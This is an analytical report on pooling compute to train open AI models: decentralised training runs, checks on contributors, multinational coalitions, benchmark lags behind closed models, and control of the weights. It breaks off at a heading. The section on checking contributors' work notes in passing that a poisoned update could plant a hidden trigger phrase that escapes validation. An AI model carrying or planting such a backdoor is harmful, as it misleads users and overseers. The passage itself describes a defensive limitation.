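Epoch AI doubts that they will continue for that long and uses two earlier networks to estimate how large training networks could become. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. At that speed, a training network could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4's training. The machines that secure Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and AI equipment of similar value could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations. Epoch AI concludes that the networks of 2025 could grow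 by 30 to 3,000 times but are unlikely to match the compute used for frontier models this decade.

The upper figure depends more on money than on technology. People bought Bitcoin machines because they expected to profit, whereas a project that gives its model away has no obvious income to share. Covenant-72B also fell below the trend. It used about eight times as many operations as INTELLECT-1, whose report came out 15 months earlier, while growth of 20-fold a year would have meant about 42 times as many, though two runs are too few to establish a slowdown.

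Companies with their own data centres have better options. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing dedicated high-speed networks to link sites that run short of power or space. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen linked sites, though it predicts that developers will build bigger data centres first. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this kind of training from community training over the internet, which would be harder for governments to detect and regulate.

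### Checking strangers' work

A contributor might send random numbers to collect a reward, copy someone else's update, or try to damage the model. Repeating every contributor's work would catch this but double the computation. Covenant AI used a system called Gauntlet that needs less computation, in which a validator tests a sample of the updates. The validator measures the model's loss on a small amount of text, applies one contributor's update, and measures the loss again. An update that lowers the loss earns a better score.

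To catch copying, the validator assigns each contributor specific text to train on. Suppose an update lowers the loss by 0.01 on the assigned text but by 0.02 on other text. Real training on the assigned text should have lowered the loss more there, so the contributor gets a negative score. The validator also checks that everyone is working from the current model, and it keeps a running ranking so that one lucky or unlucky test counts for less. Before averaging the updates, the system scales each one to the median size so that no one can dominate the result by sending a very large one.

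On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round, and Gauntlet accepted updates from 16.9 of them. The spare contributors could replace anyone who dropped out. Gauntlet's tests are better at catching useless work than subtle sabotage, because an update could improve the model's predictions on ordinary text and still train it to misbehave when a rare phrase appears in its input.

Pluralis relied more on controlling who and what could connect. A central service checked each contributor's software and issued a short-lived signed credential, and the other machines refused connections without one. New machines first received averaged weights without influencing them, and Pluralis removed any that failed two of three consecutive exchanges. Only Pluralis's own machines calculated the averages, so contributors all had to trust the company, though not one another.

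In reinforcement learning, a checker can score an answer without repeating the work of finding it, but it must also verify that the contributor used the right model. INTELLECT-2 did this with a tool called TOPLOC. Contributors submit a compact record of the model's internal calculations along with their text. The checker runs its own calculation on the finished text and compares the results, which is much faster than generating the text again.

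### Crediting and paying contributors

INTELLECT-1's contributors gave chip time for free. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) thanks companies such as Hugging Face, Arcee AI and SemiAnalysis, and many individuals by their online names. Public thanks may be enough for a company that wants to be associated with the project or an enthusiast with a spare server, but larger runs need more from each contributor. Covenant AI expected each site to have at least eight B200s. Even eight of the cheaper H100s would cost about $37,000 to rent for ten weeks, roughly the time the run would have needed with all 20 sites working throughout.

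Covenant AI rewarded contributors through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays in its own cryptocurrency. Payment depends on the validator's scores, so contributors earn more for useful updates than for merely being connected. But if the currency's price falls, their income drops while their costs stay the same. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, and the rewards usually attracted replacements quickly when contributors left. Participation was still lower than planned for part of the run, and the team had to extend its training schedule to reach the intended number of tokens.

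Pluralis received requests to join a smaller run from 612 internet addresses. It admitted 208 of them because it allowed only about 60 machines at a time. Most of the chips were consumer models, but the typical machine had 504 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Contributors could follow their score and ranking on a public website.

Pluralis's longer-term plan is to pay contributors from what the model earns. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes joint training in which no contributor can take a complete working copy of the model. People would have to use it through the network, and their fees could be divided among those who supplied the chips. This arrangement is close to Buchanan's club, since outsiders can no longer use the product for free, but it means giving up open weights. It also works only if nobody can assemble the whole model. In the 2026 run, Pluralis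 operated machines holding every part of the model and stored the checkpoints, so the company itself could have assembled it.

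## Could several countries train a frontier model together?

Governments can afford far more chips than the start-ups and volunteers that train models over the internet. The most ambitious plans for a joint model have not been carried out. Project Tapestry, an international effort that began in 2026, has so far run small tests. The plans differ mainly over whether the United States should take part and how close to the frontier the model needs to be.

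### The case for middle-sized economies

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and computers, but not enough of them to keep up with the frontier alone. The University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published the plan in November 2025.

The blueprint's economic argument is that a model costs the same to train however many people use it later, while the cost of running it grows with use. If ten countries split a training run of $6.6 billion, the blueprint's projection for the leading run of 2028, each would pay $660 million. An eleventh member would cut each share to $600 million without raising the total. Each country would then pay to run the model for its own people. A shorter article about the proposal, *Can mid-sized economies come together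 to build frontier AI?*, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies.

Abecassis and colleagues projected costs by extending past growth rates from the cost of xAI's Grok models, and they advise caution about the results. They expected the leading run of 2026 to cost $1.1 billion. As of July 2026, the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database had cost only hundreds of millions of dollars, so a single run may be easier to afford than they thought. Staying at the frontier is much harder, and they acknowledge that a partnership would have to pay for experiments and failed runs in every generation.

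They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The figure includes people who have moved to American companies, so the 87 are researchers the partnership might recruit rather than ones it already has.

### How many chips the partners could use

Abecassis and colleagues put total computing power in October 2025 at 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. These totals come from Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters, which must omit many chips, because Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI alone at the end of 2025, only two months later, was 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If the database misses chips at a similar rate everywhere, the other G7 countries have about 7 percent as much computing power as the United States.

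The plan therefore depends on machines that Europe has yet to build. Besides Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, which has 24,000 chips, the blueprint counts on five of the planned gigafactories being ready by 2027. But the European Commission opened its tender for the gigafactories only on 30 July 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). It now wants up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. Using Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of a data centre:

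€30 billion ≈ $35 billion

$35 billion ÷ $38 billion per gigawatt ≈ 0.9 gigawatts

That is about half the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and it would be split among up to seven sites. Brookings expects five American companies to invest more than $700 billion in capital projects in 2026, a rate at which they would spend $35 billion in about 18 days. Europe could pool enough compute for a final training run as large as those of recent frontier models, but it could not experiment as fast as the leading developers.

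Abecassis and colleagues reply that a partnership would not need to match American spending, because it could concentrate on a few promising methods, as DeepSeek and Mistral did when they came close to the frontier for less money. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, doubts that this would be enough. He thinks a developer with plenty of compute is more likely to find a radically better method, if one exists. He also considers the low training costs quoted for Chinese models misleading, because they leave out the research behind the final run.

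Leicht instead starts from what one major American laboratory plans to build. He estimates that matching it would take 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and cost $500 billion over four years, about 14 times the gigafactory tender. Chips and data centres would account for $275 billion to $300 billion of that. Another $65 billion would go on roughly 3,000 staff, or about $5 million per person a year, because the project would have to pay in cash what American laboratories pay in shares. Leicht calls the numbers informed guesses. According to Reed's summary of an interview, Leicht also expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

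### Aiming lower

A coalition could save money by building a less capable model. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier, to keep the market competitive so that countries using AI are not dependent on a few suppliers. Brookings would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other settings where buyers care who controls the system. Even that plan would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, partly because the estimate includes energy, chips and deployment.

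Free Chinese models weaken the case for either plan, since a government can adapt a near-frontier model without training one. Abecassis and colleagues warn against relying on this, because licences may forbid military or commercial uses and security agencies may stop developers from publishing their most capable models. The second risk is more serious, because a government can choose a model with a permissive licence but cannot make a foreign developer publish the next version.

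### Whether the United States should lead

Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, leading Western companies and US allies, including Britain, EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The partnership would order the next generation of chips in advance, because other buyers would already have taken the current one. It would then build a cluster in the United States, train a pilot model and decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger one. It could sell chips it no longer needed to approved users in member countries.

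Belfield expected that by 2030 a training run of 10^29 operations might need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. He compared this with the US-led F-35 fighter project, whose initial cost he put at $400 billion. Large oil fields, gas terminals and transport projects have cost companies $20 billion to $50 billion. A cluster costing hundreds of billions would therefore be among the largest corporate investments ever made, and Belfield thought even the richest companies would be risking their future on it.

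Five companies now invest more than the F-35's initial cost in a single year, so the United States needs its allies' money less than Belfield supposed. His other arguments for including them have held up better. ASML in the Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. Belfield also ranks an allied project above a private or purely national one for legitimacy, safety and three other qualities, but last for feasibility.

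Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want something closer to the European particle physics laboratory. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends a jointly governed institution with frontier-scale compute. Others would limit such a body to safety research or socially useful applications. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering spending €100 billion over five to seven years on AI research modelled on CERN. That would have been €14 billion to €20 billion a year, close to OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025. The gigafactory tender offers less public money in total than the lower of those annual figures.

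| Design | Members | Money | Site of the chips | Ownership of the weights | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | Middle-sized economies | Tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure | A few core sites in member countries | Members decide; the authors assume licences | Frontier models that members control |
| Belfield | The US, its allies and leading companies | Hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 | United States | The partnership, which may send copies to licensed bodies in member countries | A secure lead for the US and its allies |
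| Leicht | At first the EU, Canada and Australia | $500 billion over four years, mostly from governments | Several member countries | A company with governments as its main owners | Parity with American laboratories |
| Project Tapestry | Universities, companies and state-backed developers | Still being raised | Participants' own sites | An open shared base; participants own their adapted versions | Capable models under local control |

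### Splitting the bill and the votes

CERN's founding convention bases each member state's share of the budget on its national income and gives every member one vote in the governing council. Suppose three countries with national incomes of $5 trillion, $3 trillion and $2 trillion shared a $20 billion cluster under these rules. They would pay $10 billion, $6 billion and $4 billion. The two smaller countries could then outvote the one that paid half the bill. If votes were proportional to payments instead, the largest country would have half of them and could block any decision.

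This arrangement suits physics better than AI. CERN's research has little direct military use, as Belfield notes, so members have less reason to disagree about who may use the results. A country that pays half the cost of a frontier model will probably want more than a third of the votes on who gets the weights.

Abecassis and colleagues propose adapting CERN's principle of proportional contributions. Members could supply money, chips, data or staff, and would get access and licensing rights in proportion to what they supplied. This would give each member a reason to contribute, as early access to equipment did for Sematech's members. But governments would first have to agree on a price for chip time, since each country's access would depend on it.

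The F-35 programme sorted its partners into three tiers by financial contribution. A partner's tier affected how much technology it received, which contracts its companies could bid for and how soon it got its aircraft. The programme also became notorious for rising costs and delays. Delays would be more damaging in AI because a late model may already be obsolete.

Belfield considered three ways for the countries to make decisions: by consensus, with one vote each, or with more votes for larger contributors, as at the International Monetary Fund. He concluded that all three risked deadlock or could leave the United States outvoted. He therefore expects the United States to decide after consulting its allies, which could still withdraw if they objected. That would be faster, but it offers little to a country that wants a model because it does not trust the United States.

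The other two plans try to keep governments out of daily decisions. Abecassis and colleagues want member states to oversee appointed leaders who are free to run the project. Leicht would set it up like a private company, with a senior official from each country to handle relations with its government. Both arrangements should speed up technical choices, but they don't settle the larger political questions of how much each country pays and where the data centres go.

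### Choosing the sites

European governments already compete over who will host the computers, whose national company will lead and who will get the jobs, according to Brookings. Each government can more easily convince its voters that a large payment is justified if some of the money is spent at home. But a cluster divided among all the members would be harder to use for one training run. Low-communication training reduces that difficulty but loses some quality, which is one reason Abecassis and colleagues want fewer core sites than members.

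A long dispute over where to build could cost more than choosing the wrong country. Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled data centre economics and found that a one-year delay would cost an American facility more than a doubling of its electricity price. Losing typical state tax incentives would cost about 60 percent as much as the delay. Chips and other computing equipment make up most of the expense and cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land or labour makes little difference. If the same is true in Europe, partners should choose the sites they can connect to the grid soonest, even where power is expensive.

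Leicht would combine countries that can build quickly with others that have room for very large sites, and would add a few more for political reasons. Until the new clusters opened, the project would rent chips and take over government supercomputers. He budgets about $25 billion for this. Researchers who now use those supercomputers for other public science would lose their access.

### Depending on American chips

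A coalition that excludes the United States would still need American chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge this in their notes and assume the supply will continue. Japan's Noetra project, which has attracted investment from 44 companies and organisations, faces the same problem because its planned cluster will use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips.

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. Leicht thinks such episodes strengthen the case for a model outside American control. They also suggest that the United States might stop selling chips to a project trying to build one.

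Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" to prevent this. If Washington cut off the project's chips, the members would hold back ASML's machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips. Nvidia would suffer too, so he hopes it would lobby to keep the exports going. He calls the strategy highly risky, because it would use up the coalition's strongest bargaining assets.

ASML's position has not protected the Netherlands so far. According to guywj in *The Future's Not Set*, it has led the US government to put more pressure on the country, since Washington can retaliate through defence, finance and trade. guywj thinks several countries acting together might do better, but would have them bargain for access to American models before spending $500 billion on building their own. If bargaining failed, the same coalition could then build one. Bargaining first would lose the countries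 some time, but they would learn whether they could stay together before spending that much.

Brookings advises against such threats because they would invite the confrontation the coalition wants to avoid. It recommends stockpiling chips, buying from more suppliers and writing software that can run on different suppliers' chips. These measures could keep important services running for a while but would not supply enough chips to train successive frontier models.

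The United States could also break up a coalition by making one member a better offer. Leicht's example is Britain, which might leave in exchange for data centres and an exemption from export controls. He proposes that governments commit most of their money and infrastructure at the start, in return for shares they would lose if they left early. Sematech required members to give two years' notice before leaving for a similar reason. Such terms make leaving harder, but they also make governments more cautious about joining, and Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably take part.

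### What countries have started to build

The Trillion Parameter Consortium links supercomputing centres and research laboratories in several countries, including the United States. Its members share expertise and infrastructure to develop very large models for science and engineering. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* presents the consortium as proof that international cooperation on AI can work. But the consortium includes American institutions and focuses on science, so it does not show whether a coalition could build a general-purpose frontier model without American help.

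The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched Project Tapestry in April 2026 with the AI researcher Yann LeCun as chief science adviser. Participants would further train a shared base model on their own data. Without sharing that data, they would send back the changes to the model's weights for reviewers to check and combine. Each participant could also make a version for its own language, laws or industry and keep full ownership of it.

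Christopher Nguyen, chief architect of Project Tapestry, wants its design to prevent "capture", meaning that nobody should be able to take the model away from participants by changing business strategy. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) describes a record of every contribution and a way to undo individual changes, similar to those used in open-source software projects. A participant that left could keep its copy of the base model, but it would need its own chips and engineers to develop it further.

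The AI Alliance said at the launch that representatives of the major contributing organisations would form a governing board. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) lists setting up a legal entity and the first governance arrangements as part of the current phase, which began in September. The project plans to train a small base model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to begin larger runs and early government and industry uses in the first half of 2027. An attempt at frontier scale could follow from summer 2027 if the project has enough compute, data and money. In the meantime, participants can start from an existing open-weight model.

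The project completed its first tests on 1 September, using four sites in India, Australia and the United States. BharatGen, a government-backed Indian developer, trained jointly with Monash University in Australia. The Indian site had more chips and a faster network, so it finished its data first and used only a couple of updates from its partner. In the tests, halving the number of exchanges while keeping total training the same made the result about a third worse. A coalition of countries with very different computers would face both problems on a larger scale.

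National commitments are still modest. In June, BharatGen agreed to anchor India's initial role and help lead the work on distributed training. Vietnam's National Innovation Center and the technology company FPT are also involved. In September, talks with Vietnam's leaders affirmed an "intention to collaborate" on a national model, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026).

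None of these announcements includes an amount of chip time. BharatGen has its own allocation, which Analytics India Magazine puts at 13,640 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips would need about seven months to complete a run of 10^26 operations if BharatGen used them for nothing else. But BharatGen received them for its own models and has not publicly pledged them to Tapestry.

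## How close to the frontier have pooled projects come?

Project Tapestry does not yet have a full-size model to compare with others. Projects funded by chipmakers, governments and donors do, but none of their models has matched the best open-weight models from single companies, which trail the best closed models by roughly three to six months.

### The models side by side

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and factual knowledge into its Intelligence Index. The scores below date from November and December 2026.

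| Funding | Model | Release | Parameters, total / active (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Approximate training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 / 55 | — | — | 12 |
| Chipmaker | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | October 2026 | 120 / 12 | — | — | 14 |
| Public | Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 70 / 70 | 15 | 6.3 × 10^24 | — |
| Public | OpenEuroLLM baselines | Various | Various small sizes | — | — | — |
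| Public | K2 Horizon | By November 2026 | 375 / 23 | — | — | 18 |
| Grant and chipmaker | Ai2's Olmo Hybrid | By May 2026 | 7 / 7 | — | — | — |
| Donation | Marin 535B | Pretraining ended November 2026 | 535 / 23 | 18 | 2.7 × 10^24 | — |
| Decentralised | Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 / 72 | 1.1 | 4.8 × 10^23 | — |
| Single company | Kimi K3.1 Pro | By November 2026 | 2,800 / 104 | — | — | 46 |
| Single company | Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 1,100 / 55 | — | — | — |
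| Single company | Arcee's Trinity Large | January 2026 | — | — | 3 × 10^24, from chip time | — |
| Closed, for comparison | Claude Fable 5.2 | By November 2026 | Undisclosed | — | — | 65 |

A dash marks missing data. The model may still have been tested, since Artificial Analysis's comparison lists only 11 open-weight models. K2 Horizon comes from the Institute of Foundation Models, part of a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi. Ergo's parameter counts come from Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*.

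Fable 5.2 scores 65 only at its most expensive setting. At the next setting down, it ties its closest rivals at 62, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Two other closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, score 59 and 57 in Artificial Analysis' *Amazon Bedrock*.

Nemotron 3 Ultra scores 12, half the median for open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B*. Three members of the Nemotron Coalition have scored higher with their own models: Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small (31), Mistral Large 4 (26) and Reflection's Beam 1.0 (18). Nobody can tell whether the members do better together until Nemotron 4 comes out.

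Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared. In June, Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) gave Nemotron 3 Ultra a score of 47.7 and ranked it first among American open-weight models, but Artificial Analysis has since switched to harder tests. The model completes 53.9 percent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line, but 0.5 percent of those in version 4.0.

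Two of the models without a score can be roughly placed using other evidence. Covenant-72B did about as well as Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the multiple-choice test. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, Llama 2 70B scores 113, while the first version of GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126. If MMLU is a fair guide, Covenant-72B, the largest decentralised model with published results, was at least three years behind the frontier when it appeared. Marin's 535B model is close in size to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Inkling 2 Small, Ling 3.1 Flash and Beam 1.0, but those models score from 18 to 33, so its score after post-training is hard to predict from its size.

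### How to count a lag in months

The simplest measure of a lag is:

lag = date of the comparison − date when a closed model first reached the same score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that, as of 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier depend on the method. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index when it was released on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was already at least 153 days behind. That lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. *How far behind is open-source AI?* counts only the lag at release, which makes open models look closer. It gives 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, and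 2.2 to 9.8 months for earlier leaders. Epoch AI instead averages the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and gets four months.

Epoch AI also allows for uncertainty in the scores. It recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 percent of the samples. If Epoch AI required the open model's main estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months.

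Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, counted in hours of human work. Mozilla estimates that closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones do, and that the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A ratio of 1.74 is 0.8 of a doubling, so:

lag = 0.8 × 5.5 months = 4.4 months

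This is how long ago closed models were where open models are now. Open models would need 3.1 months to reach today's closed level if the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every 3.9 months, as Mozilla estimates. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

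The gap in points can grow while the lag in months stays about the same. In September, the best open model was three points behind the leader on the version of the Artificial Analysis index that Mozilla used. By early December, the gap was 18 or 19 points on a new version of the index, but Raschka still found a lag of about three months. Closed models had improved quickly in the meantime, and the new version included tests on which Chinese models do worse, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

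The measured lag depends even more on the choice of benchmarks than on the formula. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI suggests that open developers may tune their models more heavily to public benchmarks. It also warns that leading labs don't always release their best models, so lags measured against released models are probably too short.

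Results that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo show how uneven the gap is.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software, public) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 3.7 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work, public) | 63.3 | 46.2 | 0.0 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (research tasks, public) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 0.2 | 70.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (very long tasks, private) | 13.1 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 72.6 |

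Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Fable 5.2 on one software test but scores less than a fifth of what Fable 5.2 does on Amazon's private set of very long tasks. Amazon drew its private tests from its own businesses and ran most of the comparisons itself, which may favour Ergo. Ergo still scores far below Fable 5.2 on the very long tasks.

The table also gives a minimum lag for Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia's largest released model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April 2026, beats it on all 12 tests that Amazon reports. By that comparison, Nemotron 3 Ultra was more than seven months behind the frontier in early December.

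### Why the pooled models trail

A shortage of compute for the final run only partly explains why pooled projects trail the frontier. Training Apertus 70B took slightly more operations than the 5.8 × 10^24 that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the Epoch index, close to the 150.0 of GPT-5, which came out the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 11 times as many operations as Kimi K2.5, though it labels that figure speculative. Public institutions can therefore assemble enough compute for one run on the scale of a strong open model, but they have more trouble paying for the experiments beforehand.

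The compute needed to reach the frontier is rising. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro on 18 trillion tokens, the same number Marin used, the run took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, more than four times Marin's. Losing access to chips can slow even an experienced developer. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai delayed releases after the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies.

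Nemotron 3 Ultra's gap with the frontier is harder to explain by a lack of resources, since Nvidia has both the chips and a large team. On an independently run test of office automation, Nemotron 3 Ultra scores 3.0 and Ergo scores 70.0, though both have 55 billion active parameters. Ergo is six months newer and has twice as many total parameters, but a difference that large probably has more to do with post-training.

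Nemotron 3 Ultra's results on older tests support this. It answers 86.7 percent of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, so it does not lack basic knowledge. It fails at long tasks in which a model must use tools, notice its mistakes and continue. Developers teach these skills mainly through reinforcement learning in practice environments. The leading American laboratories pay "astronomical sums" for new environments, according to Interconnects. Developers a little behind them, often in China, buy the same environments later at a steep discount. Suppliers can also build environments that resemble tests in the Artificial Analysis index, so some of the difference in scores may come from preparation for those tests.

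A consortium could also buy training environments late, when they are cheaper. But a fully open project would want to publish them, and a seller hoping for more customers is unlikely to agree. Programming is an exception because so much code is already public, which may be why open models come closest to closed ones in that field. Nvidia publishes Nemotron's environments, according to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, so other open projects can build on them even if they don't use the model.

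Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may also have helped the Chinese companies, though several deny relying on it. Tom's Hardware expects stronger defences against distillation, together with the chip restrictions, to increase the Chinese companies' lag to as much as nine months. A public project that avoided distillation for legal reasons would need another source of worked examples.

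Some of the gap comes from prioritizing speed. According to Raschka, Nvidia reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra generates text up to 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1 and 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6 on the same Nvidia hardware. Nemotron also takes 4.7 minutes per task on the Artificial Analysis index, a third of the median for comparable models. Many customers would accept a lower score for that speed, but not a score close to zero on the work they need done. Ergo is also fast, generating more than 400 tokens a second on Amazon's own chips, so a model can be fast without scoring that low.

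The index leaves out much of what the public projects were built to do. None of its nine tests is designed to measure how well a model writes Norwegian or whether another team can repeat its training. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Apertus, Olmo and Marin are more useful than the higher-scoring Kimi to a researcher who wants to know how a model learned something.

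Size also affects who can use a model. Mozilla suggests using at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. On the September index, the best open model that fitted on one server scored 10 points less than the overall leader, and the best that fitted on a single chip scored 23 points less. A university with one server should compare Apertus with other models that fit on one server, because it could not run Kimi.

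Projects that run on donated compute can compete more easily in narrower fields. Open Athena reports that MarinDNA, a 1-billion-parameter model of DNA sequences, is competitive with the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2 despite using about 1,980 times fewer operations in training.

### What Arcee achieved alone

Arcee AI's $20 million training run tested whether a small company could manage without partners. Arcee had about 30 employees and had raised $50 million in total, according to Mint. Its previous models had started at 4.5 billion parameters. The new one, Trinity Large, came out on 27 January 2026, as Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, records. The size of the run follows from its time on Nvidia B300 chips:

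2,048 chips × 33 days × 24 hours ≈ 1.6 million chip-hours

1.6 million × 3,600 seconds × (5 × 10^14) ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

The calculation assumes that each chip ran at the speed implied for Covenant's B200s, and the true total could be half or twice the estimate. Either way, Arcee's run was on the same scale as Marin's, and Arcee finished more than nine months earlier. A small company can therefore pay for a run of this size by itself.

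Trinity Large trails Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on many leading benchmarks. In June, Artificial Analysis named the three strongest American open-weight models after Nemotron 3 Ultra. Trinity Large was not among them, and the third was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025. If Artificial Analysis had tested Trinity Large by June, then Trinity Large, which cost Arcee $20 million, was weaker than a model OpenAI had released for free five months before it.

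Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo are better evidence against the need for pooling, because each comes from a single company and is closer to the frontier than any jointly funded model. But neither company has promised to keep releasing weights. Amazon can use a free model to attract customers to its cloud, but Moonshot may stop giving its best models away if they become too expensive, as Lambert fears.

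Arcee has less money to fall back on. It plans larger models, but it needs a new round of investment to pay for them.

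## Who controls the model that comes out?

Arcee paid for Trinity Large itself, so it could decide alone what to train and when to release the model. When several parties pay, they may divide control. Control consists of five powers: choosing what to train, holding the weights, setting the licence, timing the release, and deciding whether there will be a next model.

Deciding what to train includes choosing the model's size, data and languages. Whoever holds the weights can run and alter the model, while the licence determines what other people may do with their copies. The release date affects how useful the model still is when outsiders get it. The decision about a next model matters because users soon need one. For example, Nemotron 3 Ultra ranked first among American open-weight models in June 2026 but was far behind Amazon's Ergo by December.

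### Five arrangements compared

| Power | Chipmaker's coalition (Nemotron 4) | Compute for equity (Microsoft and OpenAI) | Donated run (Marin 535B) | Public programme (Ai2's OMAI) | Multinational project (Tapestry, planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to train | Nvidia, with Mistral on the base model and advice from other members | OpenAI | Open Athena, within the limits of the donated cluster | Ai2, within the terms of its award | A board of contributors; each participant for its own version |
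| Holding the weights | Nvidia until release, then anyone | OpenAI, with a licence for Microsoft | Open Athena until release, then anyone | Ai2 until release, then anyone | Anyone for the shared base; each participant for its own version |
| Setting the licence | Nvidia | OpenAI | Open Athena | Ai2, which has to release the models openly | The board; each participant for its own version |
| Timing the release | Nvidia | OpenAI, but on Microsoft's cloud first | Open Athena | Ai2 | The board; each participant for its own version |
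| Deciding on a next model | Nvidia | OpenAI, if investors and suppliers provide the compute | Open Athena, if a donor provides the chips | Ai2, if NSF and Nvidia keep paying | The participants that supply chips |

Most of the contracts behind these arrangements are private, so the table relies on announcements and reported terms. Tapestry has not yet set up its board, and the entries assume it will have the usual powers.

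Nvidia holds more of the five powers than any other funder in the table. In the routine legal notice under its March announcement, Nvidia reserved "sole discretion" over the development, release and timing of its products. Tom's Hardware describes the partners' role in Nemotron 4 more as building momentum for open models than as co-authorship. Members can offer advice, and if Nvidia ignores it, they can put their best work into their own models instead.

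Open Athena controls nearly everything about Marin's 535B model, although it paid for none of the chips used to train it. OpenAI also kept control of most decisions about its models while Microsoft invested billions. Paying for compute therefore doesn't automatically give a funder control over the current model.

Whether a developer can train its next model always depends on someone who can supply a large amount of compute, but the arrangements differ in how easily the developer can replace that supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic have paying customers and several suppliers, so no single company can easily stop their next model, while Marin and the Nemotron members lack this protection.

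This dependence can also give a supplier influence over the current model, even without a written right to it. A developer that will soon ask for another year of chips has reason to avoid choices its donor would dislike. South Korea's science ministry used this influence openly when it dropped Naver Cloud from its contest because the company had reused part of Qwen. Private donors may have similar influence, but it would leave little public evidence.

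### What an open licence passes on

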